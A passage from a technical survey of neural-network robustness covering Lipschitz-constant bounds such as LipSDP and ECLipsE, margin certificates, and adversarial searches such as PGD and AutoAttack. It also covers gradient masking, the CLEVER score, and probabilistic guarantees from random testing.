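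The choice of norm matters even more in the network that rotates its input by 45 degrees at each layer. Interval bounds grow by a factor of 1.414 per layer and reach a trillion times δ after 80 layers. A rotation doesn't change Euclidean length, so the product of spectral norms is exactly 1 at any depth. Converting the infinity-norm bound δ to a Euclidean one multiplies it by 1.414, but only once.

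For trained networks, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is rarely close to the network's true Lipschitz constant. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, cite cases in which the product was too large by factors from 100 to more than 10²⁰. One cause is neurons that never switch on. In their example, y = ReLU(1000x) feeds z = ReLU(−1000y). Since y is never negative, z is always 0, but the product is a million.

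The product of the layer norms can also be loose because the hidden neurons have different scales. In the earlier network, h₁ = 10x, h₂ = 0.1x and the output is 0.1h₁ + 10h₂, which equals 2x. Each layer has a norm of about 10, so the product is about 100. Dividing h₁ by 10 and multiplying its output weight by 10, then multiplying h₂ by 10 and dividing its output weight by 10, makes every weight 1 without changing the function. The product is then √2 × √2 = 2, which is the network's exact Lipschitz constant. The same rescaling works for ReLU neurons.

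Kuang and colleagues searched for the best rescaling of a three-layer ReLU network trained on MNIST. The product fell from 26.78 to 21.94 in 31 seconds. A more elaborate method, ECLipsE, took almost five minutes to reach 17.88, so rescaling alone achieved more than half of that reduction.

Overestimating the activation function's constant also loosens the bound. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) report in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* that earlier papers gave the logistic function a constant of 1, although its steepest slope is 1/4. In a network with ten layers of logistic neurons, that mistake makes the product of the layers' constants about a million times too large.

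### The LipSDP matrix inequality

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues developed a tighter method, LipSDP, in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). It uses the fact that common activation functions never fall and never rise faster than their input. If a neuron's weighted sum changes by a, its output changes by some b between 0 and a. In either direction, this means that

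b(a − b) ≥ 0

For y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), let d be the change in x, and let b₁ and b₂ be the changes in the two hidden outputs. Multiplying out the terms confirms that

d² − (b₁ − b₂)² = (d − b₁ − b₂)² + 2b₁(d − b₁) + 2b₂(d − b₂)

The first term on the right is a square, and the slope condition makes the other two at least 0. The output change, b₁ − b₂, is therefore never larger than d, so the Lipschitz constant is at most 1, compared with the bound of 2 from the product of norms.

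LipSDP finds such proofs automatically. For a network with one hidden layer, let d be the change in the input vector and b the vector of changes in the hidden outputs. The hidden sums change by W₁d and the output by W₂b. LipSDP gives each neuron a multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0 and looks for the smallest L such that, for all vectors d and b,

L²‖d‖² − ‖W₂b‖² ≥ 2 Σ λᵢ bᵢ((W₁d)ᵢ − bᵢ)

The right side is at least 0 for every change that the network can produce, so the output change ‖W₂b‖ is at most L‖d‖. With Λ for the diagonal matrix of multipliers, the condition says that the following matrix, whose rows are separated here by a semicolon, has no negative eigenvalue:

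[ L²I, −W₁ᵀΛ ; −ΛW₁, 2Λ − W₂ᵀW₂ ]

The matrix's entries are linear in L² and the multipliers, so finding the smallest L is a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem that standard solvers handle. The example above used λ₁ = λ₂ = 1. Deeper networks need a larger matrix with a block for each layer.

The matrix does not include the biases, which limits how tight the bound can be. ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) has the same weights as the two-ReLU network, and its output rises with slope 1 between 0 and 1. Any method that ignores biases must give both networks the same bound, and the smallest bound valid for both is 1. Kuang and colleagues prove that a product bound on one hidden layer can be too large by a factor that grows with the layer's width, purely because of the biases. They say the semidefinite methods have the same weakness, and they expect the excess to multiply from layer to layer.

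Fazlyab and colleagues published three variants. LipSDP-Neuron has one multiplier per neuron, as above, and LipSDP-Layer has one per layer, which is faster but looser. LipSDP-Network adds multipliers for pairs of neurons, and it turned out to be wrong. In effect, it applies the slope condition to the difference between two neurons' changes:

(b₁ − b₂)((a₁ − a₂) − (b₁ − b₂)) ≥ 0

The network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) violates this condition. If x rises from 0 to 1, both weighted sums rise by 1, so a₁ − a₂ is 0. The first neuron's output rises by 1 and the second's stays at 0, so the left side is −1. Imposing the condition forces the two outputs to change equally, so a solver returns a constant of 0, although the true constant is 1.

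*Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2020) gave a counterexample to the paired variant. Later work keeps the multiplier matrix diagonal, which removes the pairs. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) restates the theorem in this form. The code page of Fazlyab and colleagues still describes the paired variant as the most accurate, but anyone who needs a sound bound has to use one of the other two variants.

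### Larger networks and smaller regions

LipSDP's matrix has a row for every neuron, which makes it slow for large networks. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) concludes that methods based on LipSDP still scale much worse than the product of norms, despite several attempts to speed them up.

*ECLipsE* (2024) splits the large matrix inequality into a sequence of small ones. At each layer, the algorithm chooses multipliers using only the weights on either side, then summarises the layers so far in a matrix that it uses at the next layer. The running time grows in proportion to the depth. The result is still an upper bound, but it is looser because the algorithm fixes early multipliers without accounting for later layers. A variant, ECLipsE-Fast, uses a single multiplier per layer and calculates it with a formula.

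*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) extended the method to local constants. At each layer, the algorithm bounds how strongly each neuron's weighted sum depends on the input, then multiplies that bound by the region's radius to get a range for the sum. A ReLU neuron that is stable over this range has a slope of exactly 1 or 0. For tanh, the range gives a narrower interval of possible slopes. Limiting the slopes in this way tightens the bound for the next layer.

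They compared the methods on random ReLU networks with 5 inputs, 2 outputs and 60 neurons per layer. The local methods used a region of Euclidean radius 1:

| Method | Bound, 20 layers | Seconds | Bound, 25 layers | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of norms | 2,694 | – | 106,596 | – |
| LipSDP-Neuron | 1.6 | 211 | 7.9 | 417 |
| LipSDP-Layer | 4.3 | 102 | 30.6 | 186 |
| ECLipsE | 4.8 | 37 | 34.2 | 44 |
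| ECLipsE-Fast | 24.1 | 0.04 | 270 | 0.05 |
| Local, most accurate variant | 3.8 | 55 | 0.002 | 36 |
| Local, formula only | 22.6 | 0.3 | 206 | 0.3 |

The most accurate local variant gave a much smaller bound than LipSDP-Neuron for the 25-layer network, but a larger one for the 20-layer network. Local information helps greatly when a network is nearly constant over the region, but otherwise it may not make up for the accuracy lost by working layer by layer. Xu and Sivaranjani say the computation LipSDP needs grows exponentially with depth. Their measured times for LipSDP-Neuron are closer to cubic growth, since going from 10 to 25 layers multiplied the time by 15.

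They also tested networks with up to 70 layers of 120 neurons. For the largest, the product of norms gave a bound of 8 × 10¹⁴. ECLipsE lowered the bound to 67,676 in 13 minutes, and the most accurate local variant lowered it to 4,764 in 24 minutes. Even the lowest bound allows the output to change thousands of times as much as the input, so it would rarely be useful in a safety argument.

The radius can affect the bound more than the choice of method does. For a network with 30 layers of 128 neurons, the local bound was 84,710 at radius 0.2 and 0.009 at radius 0.04. At the smallest radius, about 0.0003, it matched the Jacobian norm at the centre, 0.0015. That norm is a lower bound on the local Lipschitz constant, so no sound method could give a smaller upper bound there.

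The gains are smaller on trained networks. Xu and Sivaranjani trained a network on MNIST with a penalty on its Jacobian norm, and their local bounds certified a radius 6.14 times as large, on average, as the product of norms did. For a second network, trained without the penalty, the bound at a radius of 0.5 was 78.7 at every sampled input, so using local information did not tighten it. At a radius of 1/256, the bound fell to between roughly 15 and 21.

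### Exact constants

A ReLU network's Jacobian depends only on which neurons are on. In the small network y = ReLU(h₁ − h₂), the gradient is (1.5, −0.5) when all the neurons are on, (1, 0.5) when only h₂ is off, and 0 in every other case. The norms of these gradients are 1.58, 1.12 and 0. Each pattern occurs for some input, so the global constant is the largest norm, 1.58. Within 0.1 of the input (−0.5, 0.5), h₁ is always off, so the local constant is 0.

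Larger networks have too many on-off patterns to list. Jordan and Dimakis (2020) compute the local constant exactly with a mixed-integer program, which searches the patterns that occur in the region for the one with the largest Jacobian norm. Kuang and colleagues classify this as an exponential-time method, but note that the problem becomes easy for sufficiently small regions, where few neurons can switch.

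ul Abdeen and colleagues point out that computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for shallow ReLU networks. One might hope that a rough estimate would be easier, but the logic puzzles from the previous section rule that out too. Let v(x) be the sum of the clause neurons, each of which outputs 1 if its clause is false. Let n(x) be the sum, over all inputs, of the distance to the nearer of 0 and 1. ReLU neurons can compute both, along with

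y = ReLU(1 − v(x) − n(x))

Suppose the puzzle has no solution. Rounding every entry of an input x to 0 or 1 leaves at least one clause false, so v is at least 1 at the rounded point. Moving back to x lowers that clause's neuron by at most n(x). Therefore v(x) + n(x) is at least 1, and y is 0 for all inputs between 0 and 1. If the puzzle has a solution, y is 1 at that solution and 0 at the centre of the input region.

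The network's Lipschitz constant over this region is therefore 0 if the puzzle has no solution and positive if it has one. Any estimate within a factor of a million of the true constant would also be 0 in the first case and positive in the second, so we could use it to tell whether the puzzle has a solution. No fast method can guarantee even that much accuracy for every network unless all NP-complete problems can be solved quickly.

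### Layers that cannot amplify

Designers can avoid the calculation by building a network whose constant they already know. If every layer has a constant of at most 1, so does the whole network. Brau and colleagues sort the methods for building such networks by how they constrain the weights to meet this limit.

The oldest method adds the penalty ‖WᵀW − I‖²_F to the training loss. The penalty is zero when W is orthogonal, in which case W preserves the length of its input. Training balances the penalty against the classification loss, so the weights end up only close to orthogonal and the limit on the Lipschitz constant is approximate.

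Most current methods compute W from unconstrained parameters, using a formula that always gives a suitable matrix. For example, exp(θ − θᵀ) is orthogonal for every square matrix θ. In two dimensions it is a rotation, and training chooses only the angle. W can be stored after training, so the network runs as fast as an ordinary one. A third kind of method changes the optimiser so that each step moves along the set of orthogonal matrices.

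Convolutions are harder to handle because their matrices are huge. A Fourier transform breaks a convolution into one small matrix per frequency, and the formula can be applied to each, but the network must then transform its data at every layer. LipNeXt (2026) instead combines orthogonal matrices with shifts of the image, which also preserve length, and has been scaled to billions of parameters.

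The restriction makes ReLU a poor choice in plain layers. The function |x| has Lipschitz constant 1 and equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but both layers have norm √2, and scaling them down to norm 1 gives only |x|/2. One solution is to sort neurons in pairs instead of applying ReLU. Sorting x/√2 and −x/√2 gives |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2, which the weights 1/√2 and −1/√2 combine into exactly |x|. Another solution is to use layers that add their input to their output, such as x − 2ReLU(x), which equals −|x|. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that networks with such layers can approximate any single-output function with constant 1 on a bounded region.

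Kuang and colleagues argue that the plain product of norms is good enough if training takes it into account. They replace each activation with the pair cos x and sin x, whose combined slope has length 1 everywhere, so no neuron switches off. Their networks had a lower classification loss than several specialised designs for most of the limits they tested on the product of norms.

### The margin certificate

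For a classifier, the margin M is the highest score minus the second highest. Suppose the scores have Euclidean Lipschitz constant L. A disturbance of size δ moves the list of scores by at most Lδ, and the difference between two scores changes by at most √2 times that, when one falls and the other rises equally. The predicted class therefore cannot change if the disturbance is smaller than

M / (√2 L)

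If the top two scores are 2.0 and 1.3 and L is 1, the certified radius is 0.7/√2, or about 0.49. With the constant of 26.78 from the MNIST example, it would be 0.018. The calculation takes one run of the network. For the infinity norm, the same argument gives 2 in place of √2.

A large margin does not guarantee robustness without a known Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-56 with a network whose Lipschitz constant is 1 on one CIFAR-10 image. The ResNet's margin was 10.2, yet a disturbance of about 0.07 reduced it to zero. The other network had a certified radius of 0.24.

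A Lipschitz constant of 1 doesn't ensure useful certificates, because the margins may be tiny. The training loss therefore has to reward margins of at least √2ε, where ε is the radius the designer wants to certify. If two images of different classes are a distance D apart, their certified radii can add up to at most D, since otherwise the network would have to assign some point between them to both classes. A larger radius for one image therefore lowers the limit on the radii of nearby images from other classes.

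This is one reason ordinary accuracy falls. Brau and colleagues describe a loss with a "temperature" setting that designers can raise to certify more images at large radii, but doing so further reduces accuracy on undisturbed images. The loss used in BRONet (2025) reduces the waste by giving less weight to images whose margin is already large.

More training data also improves certified accuracy. Adding images from a generative model has raised it by up to 8%. Prach and Lampert (2025) found that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5%, so at that rate a 20% gain would take about 16 times as much data. Brau and colleagues chose not to rank the designs by certified accuracy, because the best choice depends on the radius and on the available memory and computing power.

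The guarantee also depends on the program that calculates L. Many programs estimate a spectral norm by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix, and this estimate approaches the true norm from below. If the estimate is 5% too low in each of ten layers, the product of the norms is 40% too low and the certified radius is 67% too large. Gram iteration, a newer method, avoids this problem because its estimate approaches the true norm from above.

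Errors of this sort can be severe. Tobler and colleagues found exploitable flaws in the published certifier for GloRo, a well-known training method. In one demonstration, the certifier classified 98.42% of the MNIST test images as robust at radius 1.58, even though at least as many of the images had adversarial examples within that radius. Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement and proved it correct with a program verifier.

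### Attention

The product bound is infinite for standard transformers, because dot-product attention has no finite global Lipschitz constant. An attention layer takes a list of vectors called tokens, such as one for each patch of an image. It replaces each token with a weighted average of all the tokens, and calculates the weights by applying softmax to that token's dot products with them.

Three tokens with one number each are enough to show the problem. Let them be s, t and −t, with all the layer's own weights equal to 1. The first token's new value is an average of the three, with weights proportional to exp(s²), exp(st) and exp(−st). At s = 0 the weights are equal and the average is 0. If s rises slightly, the weight shifts from −t towards t, and the average rises at the rate

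(2t² + 1)/3

The slope is 67 for t = 10 and 6,667 for t = 100, and it has no upper limit. The input affects the weights as well as the values they multiply, so the slope grows with the size of the tokens.

If the tokens stay within a bounded region, the constant is finite, so an engineer can still use local bounds, though they may be very large. Layer normalization, another standard part of transformers, causes a similar difficulty. It divides each token by the standard deviation of its entries, so its slope grows without limit as that standard deviation approaches zero.

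Brau and colleagues review several replacements. One uses the negative squared distance between tokens instead of their product, which gives a finite Lipschitz constant, but the bound gets worse as the number of tokens grows. Another rescales the products during training. LipsFormer (2023) replaces every problematic part. It uses the cosine of the angle between tokens instead of their product, and its normalization step only subtracts the mean. So far these changes have done more to stabilise training than to certify predictions, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

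## Searching for the largest deviation

A search gives a lower bound on the maximum sensitivity, whereas certificates and Lipschitz bounds give upper bounds. The search runs the network on many allowed disturbances and keeps the largest output deviation. Anyone can reproduce that deviation by running the network on the same input, but the search may have missed a larger one.

### Random samples and corners

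The simplest search method is to draw disturbances at random from the allowed box. With many inputs, this rarely comes near the maximum. For the linear output with 784 weights of 0.01 and errors of up to 0.1, the maximum deviation is 0.784, but the largest deviation among a million independent uniform disturbances is typically about 0.08.

For a linear output, the worst disturbance is always at a corner of the box, where every error is −δ or δ. Sampling only corners raises the largest deviation found in a million draws to about 0.14. That is still far below the maximum, because a box with 784 inputs has about 10²³⁶ corners.

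With few inputs, a program can test every corner of the input box, but a nonlinear network's largest deviation may not be at a corner. For the small network y = ReLU(h₁ − h₂) at (0, 0) with δ = 0.1, the deviations at the four corners are 0, 0, 0.05 and 0.1. The maximum is 0.125 at (0.1, 0.05), on an edge between two corners, where h₂ is about to become active.

### Projected gradient ascent

The gradient shows how to change every input at once. For the linear output, the signs of its 784 entries give the worst corner immediately, so one step reaches 0.784. Other networks need several steps. If D is the size of the output deviation, each step under the infinity norm is

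Δx ← clip(Δx + α · sign(∇D))

The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with 1, −1 or 0, and α is the step size. Clipping is the projection step, which moves any error outside the range from −δ to δ to the nearest limit. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, give the general rule of moving in the direction that increases the objective fastest for a step of a given size. Under the Euclidean norm, that direction is the gradient, and the projection shrinks Δx to length δ if it is longer. Most papers call the method projected gradient descent, or PGD, even when it is used to increase the objective.

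The search should start from a random disturbance. At Δx = 0 the deviation is 0, its lowest possible value, so the gradient there gives no useful direction. This is one run on the small network:

| Step | Disturbance | Deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.02, −0.02) | 0.01 |
| 1 | (0.06, 0.02) | 0.07 |
| 2 | (0.10, 0.06) | 0.12 |
| 3 | (0.10, 0.02) | 0.11 |

With a step size of 0.04, the search alternates between the last two points forever. Halving the step twice and continuing from the best point leads to (0.10, 0.05), where the deviation is 0.125. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced Auto-PGD, which automates this adjustment. It starts with a step of 2δ. At set checkpoints, it halves the step and returns to the best point so far if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the objective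 or if the best value has stopped improving.

A single run can also fail completely. Around (−0.05, 0.05) the small network outputs 0, so the gradient is 0 and the search never moves. About 60% of the box is flat, but the chance that ten random starts all land in the flat part is less than 1%. Restarts help much less with the three-neuron spike network, which is flat on 99.99% of its inputs. A gradient search there has to start on the spike by chance, just as random sampling has to hit it by chance.

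### Flat and noisy gradients

For classifiers, most searches maximize the cross-entropy loss instead of the deviation in the scores. The gradient of this loss can vanish even when the network is very sensitive. Suppose the correct class leads the only other class by 120 points. Softmax gives the other class a probability of about 10⁻⁵², which single-precision arithmetic rounds to 0, so the gradient becomes exactly 0. Dividing both scores by 10 leaves the prediction unchanged and restores the gradient.

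Croce and Hein found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 network. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy estimated its robust accuracy at 79.67%, but a combination of searches lowered the estimate to 40.22%. They proposed a loss that divides the correct class's lead by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so rescaling the scores doesn't change the loss. For another network, the estimate was 89.48% with cross-entropy and 0.00% with a version of the new loss that targets one wrong class at a time.

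Researchers call such failures gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, traced them to three features of published defences and found a way around each:

- Some defences include a step with no useful slope, such as rounding the pixel values. The search can run that step normally but calculate the gradient as if the step left the image unchanged.
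- Others add randomness, so the gradient differs from run to run. Averaging it over many runs gives a usable direction.
- A third group repeats a computation many times, which makes the gradient vanish or explode. Rewriting the input in terms of other variables can avoid differentiating through the repetition.

A search that uses no gradients can also get around masking. One defence keeps only the k largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to 0, so tiny input changes switch neurons on and off and make the gradient erratic. When Croce and Hein tested a network of this kind, a gradient-based method called FAB failed on every image. Square Attack, a random search that keeps only the changes that help the attack, cut the network's accuracy from 79% to 20%.

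### Defences that fell to better searches

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts how Carlini and Wagner evaded ten methods for detecting adversarial examples in 2017. A year later, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one leading conference. Seven relied on masked gradients. Their new searches broke six of those completely and one partly, and reduced the accuracy of four to 0%.

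Researchers responded by designing searches against their own defences. Tramèr and colleagues report that almost no papers did so in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. They nevertheless broke all 13 defences they studied, using only known techniques. A common mistake was to reuse a search that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Some searches also maximized an objective whose highest value did not correspond to a wrong answer, so even a perfect optimizer could have failed to find one.

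Croce and Hein re-evaluated 49 networks. Robust accuracy was lower than published for 48 of them, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 and by more than 30 for eight. In the worst case, an MNIST network's robust accuracy fell from 64.25% to zero. Robust accuracy fell much less for adversarially trained networks. The best-known one for CIFAR-10 went from 47.04% to 44.04%.

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a search is failing:

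- One large step works better than many small ones.
- A search without gradients works better than one with them.
- Random sampling finds errors that the gradient search misses.
- Raising the disturbance bound does not raise the success rate.
- The search does not always succeed even when the bound is unlimited.

One way to test a search is to let every pixel take any value. The search can then replace an image with any other image, so robust accuracy must be 0%. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports a gradient search that still left one network at 16%. A similar test works for maximum sensitivity, which can never fall as δ grows, so if the largest deviation found does fall, the search has missed a larger one.

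A search can fail even when none of these signs appear. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the five signs as a sufficient test, although some networks with masked gradients show none of them.

### AutoAttack and current robust accuracies

Croce and Hein combined four searches into AutoAttack, which PRBench uses for its worst-case figures. AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD twice with different losses, along with Square Attack and FAB, which looks for the smallest disturbance that changes the class. An image counts as robust only if all four searches fail. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) notes that AutoAttack is still the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust classifiers.

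Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, collected the results for all 186 adversarially trained networks in RobustBench:

| Data set and bound | Networks | Mean clean accuracy | Mean accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% |

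The most robust CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 classifies 93.6% of clean test images correctly, and 75.28% under AutoAttack. For at least 18% of the test images, the network therefore classifies the clean image correctly but misclassifies a disturbed version found by the search.

All these figures are upper limits on the true robust accuracy. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test, and *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) notes that single searches have since outperformed it in some studies. AutoAttack is least reliable for defences that use randomness. DiffPure, for example, adds noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model before classification. Its published robust accuracy was 70.64%, but *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites two later estimates, 46.84% and 45.83%, from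 searches that properly handled the randomness and the long computation.

Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that adapting a search to a new defence cannot be automated. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether language models can do it on their own. A program can check whether an attack succeeded by measuring the network's accuracy on the disturbed images.

### Estimating the steepest slope with CLEVER

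A failed search gives no guarantee, so in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proposed CLEVER, a score that does not depend on any particular attack. It estimates how far an input is from the decision boundary. Like the margin certificate, CLEVER divides the predicted class's lead g over another class by a Lipschitz constant L, here the fastest rate at which that lead can change near the input. Computing L exactly is too slow for large networks, so CLEVER estimates it from random samples.

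For each image, the method draws 500 batches of 1,024 nearby points. It calculates the gradient of the lead at every point and keeps the largest gradient norm in each batch. Extreme value theory says that the maximum of many independent draws, suitably rescaled, can approach only three families of distributions. Weng and colleagues fit the reverse Weibull family, which has a finite upper end a:

P(maximum ≤ y) = exp(−((a − y)/b)ᶜ) for y < a

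The fit also gives the scale b and shape c. CLEVER uses a as its estimate of L, so the estimate can be higher than any gradient norm in the sample. The distance score is g/a, capped at the radius of the sampled region.

The distribution fitted the sampled maxima well for nearly all images, but the scores were sometimes too high to be true lower bounds on the distance, which can never exceed the size of a successful adversarial disturbance. On Inception-v3, a large ImageNet classifier, the Euclidean score exceeded the size of a successful disturbance for 25% of the images when the target was the least likely class. For ResNet-50 and MobileNet, it did so for 4%. For one MNIST network, the average score was 3.31, although a search had found disturbances with an average size of 2.35.

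*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) argues that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound" and shows that CLEVER's error can be arbitrarily large. Its example places a staircase function before the network, which rounds each pixel to one of 255 levels per unit. The network behaves almost as before, but its gradient is zero except at the jumps, which random samples almost never hit. CLEVER therefore treats the network as constant and gives it the highest possible score. The theory behind CLEVER excludes functions with jumps, but replacing each jump with a very steep ramp satisfies the theory and hides the slope almost as well. Goodfellow adds that rounding inside a computer can have the same effect without warning the user.

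Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that CLEVER is meant for designers who know how their network works. Such a designer can calculate the gradient as if the staircase left the image unchanged, as Athalye and colleagues did. Weng, Zhang and colleagues tested this on a 121-layer ImageNet network. For randomly chosen target classes, the average score was 0.356 without masking, 0.262 with coarser pixel values and 0.278 with JPEG compression, so neither kind of masking inflated the score.

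The reply works only for masking that the designer knows about, which Goodfellow had already allowed for. It also does not turn the estimate into a bound.

### Steering samples towards steep regions

Nazarov and colleagues also sample gradient norms, but they return the largest one they find without extrapolating. This is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant if the software returns valid derivatives, which it may not do at a kink. For example, the function ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − x is always 0, but software that sets the slope of ReLU at 0 to 0 returns a slope of −1 at x = 0. Random samples almost never land on such a point.

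To find steep regions faster, their algorithm divides the input space into boxes and draws each sample from the box with the highest score:

score = largest norm so far + c · s · √(ln(t + 1)/n)

Here t is the number of samples so far, n is the number from this box, s measures how much the norms in the box vary, and c is a constant the user chooses. A box scores highly if it has produced a large norm, or if its norms vary widely and it has had few samples. From time to time, the algorithm cuts the highest-scoring box in half along its longest side.

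They compared this method with uniform sampling, an exact mixed-integer program and the LipSDP upper bound on networks that distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s. Each network has 784 inputs and two outputs:

| Neurons in hidden layers | Steered samples | Exact constant | LipSDP | LipSDP ÷ samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 77.08 | 77.09 | 100.77 | 1.3 |
| 8, 8 | 79.02 | 79.25 | 104.73 | 1.3 |
| 20, 20 | 290.13 | 349.67 | 479.54 | 1.7 |
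| 8, 8, 8 | 89.87 | unknown | 125.98 | 1.4 |
| 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 94.15 | unknown | 429.07 | 4.6 |

Steered sampling was almost exact for the two smallest networks, but its estimate was 17% too low for the network with two layers of 20 neurons. It took 45 seconds on that network, while the exact program took six. Steering improved on uniform sampling only for that network, where uniform sampling gave 277.22 in 12 seconds. Steering probably helped so little partly because the networks have many inputs. The algorithm splits boxes at exponentially growing intervals, so if each interval is twice the last, 150,000 samples allow only 17 splits across 784 dimensions. Steering had a clearer advantage in tests with fewer inputs.

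In a separate test with a 60-second limit, steered sampling handled 11 hidden layers of 64 neurons, or 704 neurons. LipSDP reached 576 neurons and the exact program 192. These networks were untrained. Finishing 50,000 samples in time does not show that the result is accurate, and exact values to check it against were available only for the smallest networks.

The exact Lipschitz constant of the five-layer network is unknown. It could be anywhere from 94, the sampled value, to 429, the LipSDP bound. Nazarov and colleagues call LipSDP very loose on this network because its bound is 356% above the sampled value, but the samples may have missed the steepest region. On the network with two layers of 20 neurons, where the exact value is known, sampling and LipSDP were both far from it.

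### Bracketing the maximum

The maximum deviation lies between the lower bound from a search and the upper bound from a certificate. For the small network at (0, 0), gradient ascent found a deviation of 0.125, which equals the upper bound from branch and bound, so this is the maximum. When the two bounds differ, more searching can raise the lower bound, but lowering the upper bound requires tighter relaxations or more splitting.

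The lower end of the interval has to come from a deviation that the network actually produces. A lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, such as the largest sampled gradient norm, cannot provide it, because even the exact constant times δ can exceed the maximum sensitivity, as it does for the small network at (0, 0).

The same approach gives lower and upper bounds on robust accuracy. One MNIST network in Croce and Hein's evaluation had a certified accuracy of 93.32% at a disturbance bound of 0.3, and AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%. That left 64 of the 10,000 test images undecided. The designers had trained that network to be easy to certify, as Kaulen did with the CIFAR-10 networks whose undecided share ranged from 1% to 14%. RobustBench records accuracy under AutoAttack but no certified accuracy, so its figures give only the upper bound. The true robust accuracy of the network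 at 75.28% could be lower by an unknown amount.

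## Guarantees that hold with high probability

When the bounds from searches and certificates are far apart, an engineer can instead use random tests to estimate the probability of a harmful disturbance. These tests can give an estimate with a stated confidence, even for networks too large to verify. The estimate holds only for disturbances that follow the distribution used in the test.

### The case for accepting some risk

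*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a network that classifies objects in the path of a self-driving car. Even if the network is trained well, some disturbance can probably fool it, and it is probably too large to verify. The manufacturer must still decide whether to deploy it. A single counterexample is little help, because it does not show whether the network fails under one disturbance in ten or one in a trillion.

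Engineers already accept some risk from other components. They rate a nuclear plant's emergency shutdown system, for instance, by its probability of failing when needed. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, argues that if nobody is trying to make a network fail, its risk of failure only needs to be below an acceptable threshold. According to *Data-Driven Certification of Neural Networks with Random Input Noise* (2020), random errors are often more realistic than worst-case ones.

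Accepting a small risk can also make the bound much tighter. *PROVEN* (2018) applies Hoeffding's inequality to the linear functions that enclose a network's output in a relaxation. For the linear output with 784 weights of 0.01 and independent errors of up to 0.1, the maximum deviation is 0.784, but by Hoeffding's inequality, fewer than one disturbance in a million moves the output by more than 0.151. This calculation needs no sampling, but the errors must be independent.

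### What a clean test proves

Suppose a tester draws N independent disturbances and none of them causes a violation, such as an output deviation above a chosen limit. If each disturbance had probability ε of causing one, the chance of such a clean test would be (1 − ε)ᴺ. This is below β whenever ε exceeds

ln(1/β) / N

For 95% confidence, β is 0.05 and ln(1/β) is about 3, so the violation probability is below 3/N. The rule applies to any network, regardless of how many inputs it has.

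Xiang and colleagues' robotic arm network had 5,000 clean runs, so the rule gives 95% confidence that less than 0.06% of joint angles drawn in the same way are unsafe. The 95% means that if the true share were 0.06% or more, at most one such test in 20 would find no unsafe angles.

Reducing β from 0.05 to one in a billion takes only seven times as many samples. Reducing the violation probability takes far more, and a bound of one in a million requires 3 million runs without a violation at β = 0.05. Even a violation probability of 0.06% may be too high for a network that runs ten times a second, because it would allow about 22 violations an hour.

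If the test finds violations, the tester can bound the violation rate by the largest ε at which the probability of seeing that many or fewer is still at least β. With 10 violations in 5,000 runs, the observed rate is 0.2% and the 95% upper bound is about 0.34%.

### Sampled quantiles and the scenario approach

The tester doesn't have to choose the limit in advance. The largest deviation among N random disturbances can serve as the limit, and with 95% confidence, a new random disturbance exceeds it with probability below 3/N. This largest deviation is therefore a lower bound on the maximum sensitivity and an upper bound on the deviation for nearly all disturbances.

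One outlier can make that limit very large, so some methods, such as conformal prediction, use a lower-ranked deviation. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026) compares conformal prediction with other methods. With 999 samples and an error rate of 1%, conformal prediction takes the tenth-largest deviation as the limit. Over many repetitions of the procedure, a new disturbance causes a deviation above the limit 1% of the time on average, but in one repetition out of 20 the true rate is above about 1.6%. Using the fifth-largest deviation instead gives 95% confidence that the true rate is at most 1%.

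The tester must also choose the rank before seeing the data. Dietrich and colleagues point out that an earlier paper derived the error rate from the observed number of violations, which invalidates the guarantee. Their correction divides β by the number of possible violation counts. For 999 samples without a violation, this raises the 95% bound from 0.3% to 1.0%.

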